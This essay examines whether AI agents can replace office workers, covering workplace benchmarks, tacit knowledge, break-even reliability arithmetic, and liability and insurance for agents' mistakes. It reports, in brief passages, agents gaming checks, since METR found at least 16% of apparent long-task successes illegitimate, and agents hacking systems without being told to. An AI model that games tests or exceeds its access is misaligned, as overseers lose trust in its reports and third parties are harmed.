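The score slightly understates what the agents can do, because Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as agents reach the required standard. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index of general capability, still fell short when Hong tested them in November.

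An agent that passed all 11 tasks might still not replace anyone. Ho expects that as AI takes over parts of his job, he will spend more time on whatever it can't yet do. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare podcast questions in advance. If Claude became better at this than they are, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks work can keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't discover what else a job requires until the obvious parts are done.

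### A full day in a simulated company

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests many of these requirements together. The benchmark has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook. The handbook contains 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Over a nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests while advancing a project that involves several departments and includes steps only its colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so it has to change its plans without forgetting earlier work.

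The agent passes a day only if it completes every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models, 13 passed fewer than 20% of the days.

All-or-nothing scoring can make small differences between models look large. If a day had 20 separate responsibilities, an agent that handled each one correctly 98% of the time would pass about 67% of days, while one that did so 92% of the time would pass about 19%. The weaker models may therefore be doing most of the work correctly. But an employer who leaves an agent unsupervised needs the whole day to go well, and even Fable 5.2 failed about three days in ten.

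It is hard to say how a person would compare with an AI agent on ORGWorld. Barres and colleagues reviewed ORGWorld and similar tests and found that only their own, CoworkerBench, reported scores for people who took the agent's place. Professionals working without an AI assistant fully passed only 6.2% of their sped-up days in CoworkerBench, so a human newcomer might fail many of ORGWorld's days too. But ORGWorld's colleagues speak lines that its designers wrote in advance, whereas real colleagues can misunderstand a request or have reasons not to help. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 forerunner of these tests set in a simulated software firm, used colleagues mostly as sources of information.

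### Which requirements are closest to being met?

Agents look closest to meeting the requirements that involve finding and passing on written information. They usually identify the right colleague to ask, and the three strongest setups in CoworkerBench passed 91.1% of the checks on keeping people informed. Agents may be nearly as close to meeting the requirement to set priorities, since Fable 5.2 had to rearrange its work as new events came in to pass 39 of ORGWorld's days.

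Following up and noticing unassigned work seem harder. An agent doing the clerk's job in accounts payable would probably message the right person in the warehouse about the ten missing cartons, but it might not write again after that person replied "I'll check".

Agents seem further from being able to use discretion and check their own work. The three strongest setups passed only 74.1% of the checks on discretion and fairness. If an agent sees nothing wrong with making a promise without approval, it won't catch the mistake by rereading its e-mail.

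Learning over months is probably the requirement furthest from being met, and the hardest to judge from the evidence so far. Ou's result covers ten playthroughs of a game, and the tests in CoworkerBench and ORGWorld each last one workday. None of these can show whether an agent would improve at a job over several months.

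## Does tacit knowledge protect office work from automation?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated, or cannot state, as explicit rules. Office workers have some of it, and people have long argued that computers therefore can't take over their jobs. The argument goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper, quotes his example that we can recognize a face we know among a million, but usually can't say how.

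### The routine-task argument

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to spell out every step the machine would take. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) therefore called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. Its examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check, both of which most adults find easy.

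In their model, the economy's output is

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

where R is routine labor, C is computers, N is nonroutine labor and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labor are added together, so one can fully replace the other. Nonroutine labor multiplies the total, so cheaper computers make nonroutine workers more productive. If β is one half, for example, four times as much routine input doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work produces.

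US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Routine work declined from the 1970s and nonroutine office work grew, mostly in the industries adopting computers fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, these shifts were small. Computers took over calculations from bookkeepers and other workers.

Autor later named the obstacle in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense are the hardest to automate because people understand these skills only tacitly. On this view, a computer would take over the accounts-payable clerk's arithmetic, but the clerk would still decide whether a small difference on an invoice matters.

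### Learning without rules

The argument that tacit knowledge protects office work assumes that workers rely on rules they can't state, and that programmers can automate only what someone can state. Machine learning has made the second assumption false. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an e-mail that refuses an employee a raise. A language model will probably write it in a professional and conciliatory tone because it was trained on many such refusals, even though no programmer defined "professional". Software also now drives taxis through city traffic and reads handwritten checks.

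Autor and colleagues allowed that computers might one day work without explicit instructions. They wrote that the need for such instructions was a binding constraint "at present", and noted in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the spread of computers. Autor's 2014 paper discussed machine learning as a way around Polanyi's paradox.

Philosophers still disagree about what tacit knowledge is. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire it, in the sense of rules that they represent only implicitly but that still affect what they do. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge can't be written down even in principle, because it depends on many variables that continuously affect one another. Even if both are right, tacit knowledge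 might not protect anyone's job, since a model doesn't need the rules to be written down.

Machine learning could even make tacit knowledge more valuable to an employer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) points out that a person can apply it only during working hours, while a firm can run as many copies of a model as its computing power allows.

But a model does need examples, so a stronger version of the argument is that some of what workers know leaves no record, or too little for a model to learn from.

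### Which late invoice to leave alone

The sociologist Harry Collins studies how people pass on knowledge that isn't written down. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. Scientists in the US had already built one and published instructions, but nobody managed to copy it from written sources alone. A short electrical lead was one of the things that mattered, and early builders copied it from existing lasers without knowing why it worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can't have been knowledge if nobody knew it. The objection makes little difference for automation, because a model that copied successful designs would have copied the short lead too.

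Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. People usually use them together, as in this invented example. At the wholesaler where our accounts-payable clerk works, a colleague collects the money that customers owe. One morning in July she finds three overdue invoices. She sends reminders about two of them but not the third, which a hotel owes.

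Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that someone else needs it. In this case, the hotel's owner once told the collections clerk on the phone that he is short of cash until his summer guests have paid. She would tell a colleague who asked. The call left no record, but the ledger shows that the hotel has paid late but in full every September for six years, and a model could learn to predict this.

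The clerk's decision not to send the hotel a reminder would be harder for the model to learn from, because in the records it looks the same as forgetting to send one. She has never sent the hotel a reminder, so the data doesn't show how the owner would react. A model that had learned to leave the hotel alone might also keep doing so after the hotel was sold, because it wouldn't have learned the reason.

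Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Typing is the obvious office example. Skilled typists slow down if they think about where the keys are, but Collins regards this as a fact about human bodies, since a machine can type quickly without fingers. Keystrokes and mouse movements are also easy to record, so bodily skill offers remote workers little protection from automation.

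Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. The collections clerk also has to judge how late is too late, and which customers would take a reminder as an insult. The answers depend on the firm and its trade, and they can change without announcement. For instance, if a competitor starts trying to win the hotel's business, the sales team may want everyone to be especially patient with the hotel.

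Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". However, the rules of a language are a standard example of collective knowledge, and language models have learned to follow them very well from text. So a machine can acquire at least some collective knowledge from the record that knowledge leaves. The wholesaler's customs are harder to learn this way because they have left a far smaller record than the English language has.

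Much of that record may also be missing because people talked instead of writing. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through mostly spoken conversations within closed groups of experts. A model trained on published papers might have been trained on the fringe paper but would have missed those conversations. Remote workers are more exposed to automation in this respect than physicists who meet in a corridor, because an employer could keep transcripts of their video calls.

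### The customer-support study

The best evidence that software can learn unstated practice comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied 5,172 people answering technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of these workers were in the Philippines, and their customers were small US businesses. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The workers could edit or ignore its suggestions.

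The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, labeled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the worker a top performer. The assistant could therefore learn good habits that nobody had listed. For example, the best workers often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

Workers got access at different times, mostly between the fall of 2020 and the end of that winter, partly because only two people were available to train them. This let the researchers compare changes in output between workers who had just received the assistant and those who still didn't have it. They had data on three million chats.

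The assistant raised the number of problems that workers solved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. An earlier version of the paper reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices.

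The assistant may have passed on the best workers' unstated practice to everyone else. This would explain why the best workers gained nothing, since the assistant was suggesting what they already did. Some of the other workers also seem to have learned from it. After about three months with the assistant, they handled chats faster than before, even when it crashed. Only those who had followed its advice closely improved this way. The weaker workers' messages also became more like the stronger workers', but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because the customers' questions may have changed too.

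The transfer of tacit practice plausibly explains some of the 15% gain, but nobody knows how much, and other factors probably contributed. The assistant linked to technical documents, which are explicit knowledge. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems (14%, against 10% for the most common), as one would expect if it was helping people find answers already written down. It also improved the workers' English. The study compared the assistant with no assistant, so it can't show whether an assistant trained only on average workers' chats would have done just as well.

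Customer support is also unusually easy to learn from. Each chat records nearly all of the work and ends with the problem either solved or unsolved. The collections clerk might decide what to do about the hotel once a year, and she could wait another year to find out whether she was right. Even in customer support, the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and workers followed only 38% of its suggestions. Current models are much more capable, so these figures would probably be better today.

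The study also suggests that relying on the assistant could weaken its training data over time. The best workers followed more and more of its suggestions, even though their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Their chats were also its best training material, so if they stop coming up with their own answers, the firm will have fewer new examples of expert work to train it on. The study found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study period, but most of the workers had used it for only a few months.

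### Recording work to train agents

Most office work leaves a less complete record than a support chat does, so employers have started to record more of it. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, quotes Meta as saying that to build agents for everyday tasks on computers, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". Meta said it would not use the data for anything else.

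More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month it decided to pause the whole program over security concerns, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an internal leak had exposed some of the collected information across the company.

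A log like Meta's would capture how people operate software better than it would capture why. It would show the collections clerk opening the hotel's account and closing it again, but the model would have to infer her reasons. Recording also depends on employees' cooperation. Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, and a worker who believes she is training her replacement has a reason to keep more secrets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide, which might encourage them to cooperate.

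Firms can also try to get the knowledge directly from their workers. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading Japanese companies have begun pilot projects that use generative AI to pass on workplace know-how, which Japanese firms have long regarded as a competitive strength. Recording relational knowledge could take little effort. For example, the collections clerk could add a one-line note to the hotel's account to keep an agent from pursuing payment too aggressively.

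### Can agents infer a norm from examples?

Even a good record is useful only if the agent can work out the norm behind it. When Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, Hong and colleagues found that the agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up patterns from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having examples of the house style, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean and simple one.

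The comparison favors the designer, who had presumably learned the style by working there, and one chart is weak evidence. But Fable 5.1 had less to learn from than the customer-support assistant, whose developer had trained it on many good and bad conversations and labeled the results. Fable 5.1 had only the examples it was given for the task. If these were all finished charts, they wouldn't have shown which drafts an editor had rejected for being too crowded. Tacit knowledge is therefore likely to protect office work longest where examples are scarce and nobody records which ones turned out badly.

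Cotra and Lee discussed a similar problem in chip manufacturing. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on the missing knowledge, because automating such valuable work is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

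Both replies apply less well to the wholesaler. Thousands of firms would buy a model trained on debt collection in general, so developers have good reason to build one, but they have little reason to train a model on how this wholesaler treats this hotel. Trial and error would work, but the agent might learn to leave the hotel's owner alone only after offending him.

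## How reliable and cheap must an agent be to replace a worker?

An agent that sometimes offends a customer may still be worth using if it is cheap enough. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save its employer money, as long as someone catches the failures and a human worker would have charged a lot for the same work.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a firm gives a project to an agent, has someone check the result, and pays a person to redo the whole project if the agent has failed. Call the person's price h, the cost of running the agent a, the cost of checking v, and the agent's probability of success p. The firm always pays for the agent and the check but pays the person only after a failure, so the expected cost is

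a + v + (1 − p)h

This is less than h, the price of hiring the person in the first place, whenever

p > (a + v) / h

The average project in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) costs about $600 when a person does it. If an agent costs $50 per project, checking its work costs $100, and a person redoes each failed project for $600, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save money. The best agent on the index, Claude Fable 5.2, completes about 41% of projects. At that rate, the expected cost is $504 per project, a saving of $96.

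An agent must be more reliable to break even on cheaper projects. If the agent and the check still cost $150 together, the agent must succeed 75% of the time to break even on projects priced at $200, the median on the RLI. On a project worth less than $150, it would lose money even if it always succeeded.

An employer can also save more by choosing what to delegate. Suppose the agent always completes 41 projects out of 100 and never completes the other 59. A manager who could tell them apart would give the agent only the 41, and the average cost would fall from $504 to about $416. Agents' results partly follow this pattern. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer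 with a recurring task can find out which group it belongs to by having the agent try it a few times. This is harder with freelance projects, because clients rarely order the same one twice.

### When errors slip through

So far the checker has caught every failure. Suppose instead that she catches a share d of them, and that each failure she misses costs the firm L, including any damages it has to pay. The expected cost becomes

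a + v + (1 − p)[dh + (1 − d)L]

If she catches 90% of failures and each missed one costs $5,000, the expected cost rises from $504 to about $764, even though only 6% of projects end in a missed error. Hiring the person for $600 would then be cheaper.

The agent would be worth using again if it succeeded at least 57% of the time, if the checker caught more than 96% of failures, or if a missed failure cost less than about $2,200. Better checking may be the easiest change. The firm could spend up to $196 on a check that caught every failure and still break even, enough to pay for about nine hours of work at RLI freelancers' rates.

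Automated checking is cheaper than human review but misses more failures. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. It must have accepted at least 12% of the failed projects, so it caught at most 88% of them. Even if it were free, a check that caught 88% of failures would leave the expected cost in the example at about $716. Software tests also miss failures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, reports that when METR reviewed agents' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

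The comparison also assumes that people never make expensive mistakes. Including these mistakes would raise the cost of using people, but it would also add to the cost of using the agent, because people redo the projects the agent fails. In the example, the agent would become the cheaper choice only if people made an unnoticed $5,000 mistake in more than about 7% of projects.

### Many steps, one mistake

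Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To complete 99% of such tasks without a mistake, the agent would have to get 99.99% of steps right. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look minor on a benchmark of single steps, but it could turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds.

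This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. In practice, an agent can fix some of its mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it will finish the task about 90% of the time. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes therefore raises the completion rate as much as making a tenth as many.

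### Time horizons

METR measures how well agents do longer tasks. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of software tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each agent on every task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured in the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

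In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why success falls with length. He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 0.5^(t/T)

For p to be 80%, t must be 0.32T, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p to be 99%, t must be 0.0145T, or about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take nearly four hours and 99% of tasks that take ten minutes.

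METR's measurements show an even wider gap. According to Metavert, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. It thought the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. The public models' 80% horizon is about an eighth of their 50% horizon, instead of a third, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. If an agent finds some short tasks very difficult and some long ones easy, its success rate will drop below 80% at short task lengths and then decline slowly as tasks get longer.

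METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the horizons it does publish. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, so if horizons doubled every five months, agents would take about two and a half years to go from completing half of the tasks of a given length to completing 99% of them.

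The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy". Part of the problem is that the best models now complete most of METR's tasks, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. With most tasks solved, the results also depend more on the method of analysis, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By November, METR was warning that capabilities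 relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Horizons on real work may be far shorter. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs depend on context and other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with data OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their own companies. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the METR figure is 133 and 177 times longer. Comparing the same models on both scales reduces these ratios to 33 and 41.

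In an addendum, Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. But real jobs also include impossible requests, which employees are expected to recognize. Even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, an 80% horizon measured on clean software tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office.

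### Longer freelance projects are no harder

The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons for the RLI but couldn't, because agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

This is a serious problem for Ord's model of remote work in general. The model assumes that the risk of failure grows with every minute a task would take a person, but on the RLI the kind of project seems to matter much more than its length. The result doesn't refute the model for software, where success does fall with length, though less smoothly than the model implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily.

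The RLI finding is also limited because it comes from agents that completed fewer than one project in six, and because a long architecture project differs from a short audio project in much more than length. Compounding could still make a long animation harder than a short one, but comparing across different kinds of work would obscure that effect. The Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve.

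If the finding holds, long projects are better to delegate to an agent than short ones, because a person charges more for them while the agent is no less likely to succeed. Suppose the agent costs $50 and checking its work costs a sixth of what the person charges, as in the example. The break-even success rate would be 42% for a $200 project, 25% for a $600 project and 19% for a $2,000 project.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI on more than 3,000 tasks from across the labor market, distinguishes between abrupt gains on small sets of tasks and gradual gains on most tasks at once. With gradual gains, success rates would rise on short and long projects together, and each kind of work would become worth delegating when its success rate passed its own break-even point. Expensive work that is easy to check would be worth delegating first.

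### Consistency on easy questions

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that does a task correctly once will do it correctly again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times, without tools.

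The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%. The gaps between models were much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try, but 29 points behind (63% against 92%) when all 16 answers had to be right.

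If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. An employer can discover such failures by testing, but retrying won't fix them.

However, failures on one variant were a poor predictor of failures on the others. In most groups where a leading model made mistakes, it got three of the four variants right every time. So an agent that has read a supplier's invoices correctly for months could still misread one with a slightly different layout.

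Vision errors caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers, which matters for an agent that works from screenshots. Many mistakes would also be hard to spot. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, like a delivery count of 41 cartons instead of 40. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, and OpenAI's in 7%. A checker could use such warnings to decide where to look, but only if the models hedge less often when they are right, which Kelly and colleagues didn't measure.

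A person answering alone was right 91% of the time on the original question in each group, even though the study had already excluded questions that more than one in four people got wrong. The best models beat this on a single try. The study didn't ask the same people the same question repeatedly, so it can't show whether people were also less consistent than those models.

### What agents cost compared with wages

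In its July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety budgeted $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Most projects finished without reaching these limits, so the average cost was probably lower. $50 pays the median bookkeeping clerk for about two hours and $150 for about six, while the average RLI project took a professional 29 hours.

An agent is therefore cheap per attempt, but an employer also pays for its failures. The table applies the first formula to a $600 project with $100 of checking. It assumes that each agent spends its full budget and that the checker misses nothing. Fable 5.2 is listed once for each July budget.

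| Agent | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Agent cost per success | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 | $713 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 | $700 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 | $755 |
| Fable 5.2, smaller budget | 41% | $50 | $122 | $504 |
| Fable 5.2, larger budget | 41% | $150 | $366 | $604 |

None of the July agents would have saved money on a typical mix of projects. Fable 5 would have cost the firm more than Opus 4.8 despite its higher success rate. With the larger budget, even Fable 5.2 would cost slightly more than the person. If Opus 4.8 had been free, the firm would still have expected to pay $650, because it would have had to check every project and redo 11 out of 12.

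A firm can sometimes make a model more reliable by paying for longer reasoning. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased the share of groups it got entirely right from 63% to 80%. The gain was 42 percentage points on math and rule-following, but only three on vision. Extra spending may therefore improve an agent's calculations much more than its reading of a crowded screen.

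### Which kinds of work tolerate errors?

Errors are tolerable when people can spot them quickly and undo them easily. A client who orders ten logo ideas can reject nine at a glance, so an agent that is usually wrong may still be useful. Someone looking for a half-remembered contract can open the file the agent found and see at once whether it is the right one. In programming, automatic tests catch many faults before customers see them.

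An agent must be more reliable in research and technical design, because finding a mistake, such as a bad setting in an experiment or a wrong dimension in a drawing, can take almost as long as doing the work. As the cost of checking approaches what a person would charge to do the work, the break-even success rate approaches 100%, however cheap the agent is.

Payments require the lowest error rate, because automating each one saves so little. If the accounts-payable clerk spends five minutes on an invoice, her time costs about $2, which is the most that even a free agent could save. A single $45,000 payment to a fraudster would cancel the savings on 22,500 invoices. To save money, the agent would have to make fewer than one such mistake per 22,500 invoices, beyond those the clerk would have made anyway. No published test comes close to showing whether an agent can do this, since a benchmark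 with a few hundred tasks can't detect a failure that happens once in 20,000.

The wholesaler could still give the agent most of her invoices. An error in matching an invoice to an order usually shows up when the supplier complains, and someone can correct it. If a person approved every change of bank details and every large payment, the agent's worst mistakes would cost much less. But the firm would still be paying a clerk, who would spend her day on the few cases where a mistake is expensive.

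## Who is accountable for an agent's work?

The wholesaler might want a person to approve payments even if the agent made fewer mistakes. If a clerk sends $45,000 to a fraudster, her manager can ask what happened and warn or dismiss her. A court can order a negligent accountant to pay damages, and a professional body can take away his license. None of this works on an agent, which has no job, money or license to lose. The objection is that a person must therefore answer for the agent's work, and can't do so properly without understanding it, which may take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

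The idea that computers can't be accountable is older than AI agents. An article on Mondaq traces it to IBM in 1979. How much this limits automation depends on what accountability is for, and accountability has at least four functions.

| Function | How an employee provides it | What could replace it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for harm | Her employer pays, and occasionally she does | Payment by the firm, its insurer or the agent's supplier |
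| Deterrence | She could lose her job or license | Fines, lawsuits and higher premiums for the firm |
| Explanation | She can say what she did and why | Records of the agent's actions and permissions |
| A licensed signature | A lawyer, auditor or doctor puts a license at risk | Nothing, unless lawmakers change the rules |

Compensation is the easiest to replace, because it rarely came from the employee anyway. Few clerks could repay $45,000.

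### Who pays for an agent's mistakes?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

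Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, but the tribunal could decide who should pay without knowing why the chatbot had made the mistake.

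This was a small-claims case about a chatbot that only gave information. Later rulings and rules mostly point the same way:

- **Germany.** In June 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The court rejected the defense that users could check for themselves, according to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*. Google plans to appeal.
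- **California.** Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.
- **United Kingdom.** In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells firms that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.
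- **United States.** Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, compared agents to tools in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that he sees talk of agents as if they were people as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

Deciding who should pay is harder when nobody was careless. Under English law, an employer is liable if an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of her work, even if the employer trained and supervised her well. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on harm from AI, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concludes that this "vicarious" liability doesn't extend to AI, because it covers only the wrongs of other legal persons, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. A victim without a contract would usually have to show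 that the firm itself was careless, for example in how it tested the agent. If nobody was at fault, the victim typically bears the loss, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. There are exceptions for duties that an organization can't hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely.

The statement isn't binding, but if courts follow it, a firm could sometimes reduce its liability by replacing an employee with an agent. Schneier warns against giving firms this incentive and thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Hawthorne raises a similar problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Negligence law may be inadequate if agents can harm outsiders even when everyone takes reasonable care.

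Criminal law has a gap too. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, one of the main statutes applies only if a person gained access intentionally, which is hard to show if an agent broke in without being told to. Senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

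A firm that has to pay might try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports the UKJT's view that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman warns of a "squeezed middle" of companies that are liable for an AI product but can't get the developer of the underlying model to share the risk.

### Why insurers are cautious

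Ordinary business insurance used to cover many losses from AI because the policies didn't mention it, but insurers are starting to exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional clause excluding injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). By November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

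Lyons explains that AI can turn one isolated error into thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an error that costs $100,000, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will very rarely receive more than 20 claims in a year. But if every firm uses the same model and all the errors come from one fault in that model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

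Specialist insurers may fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk itself. An insurer like this could also help deter carelessness by charging careless firms more. Harbor has just raised $10 million, which wouldn't cover much of the losses if many of its customers' agents had the same fault.

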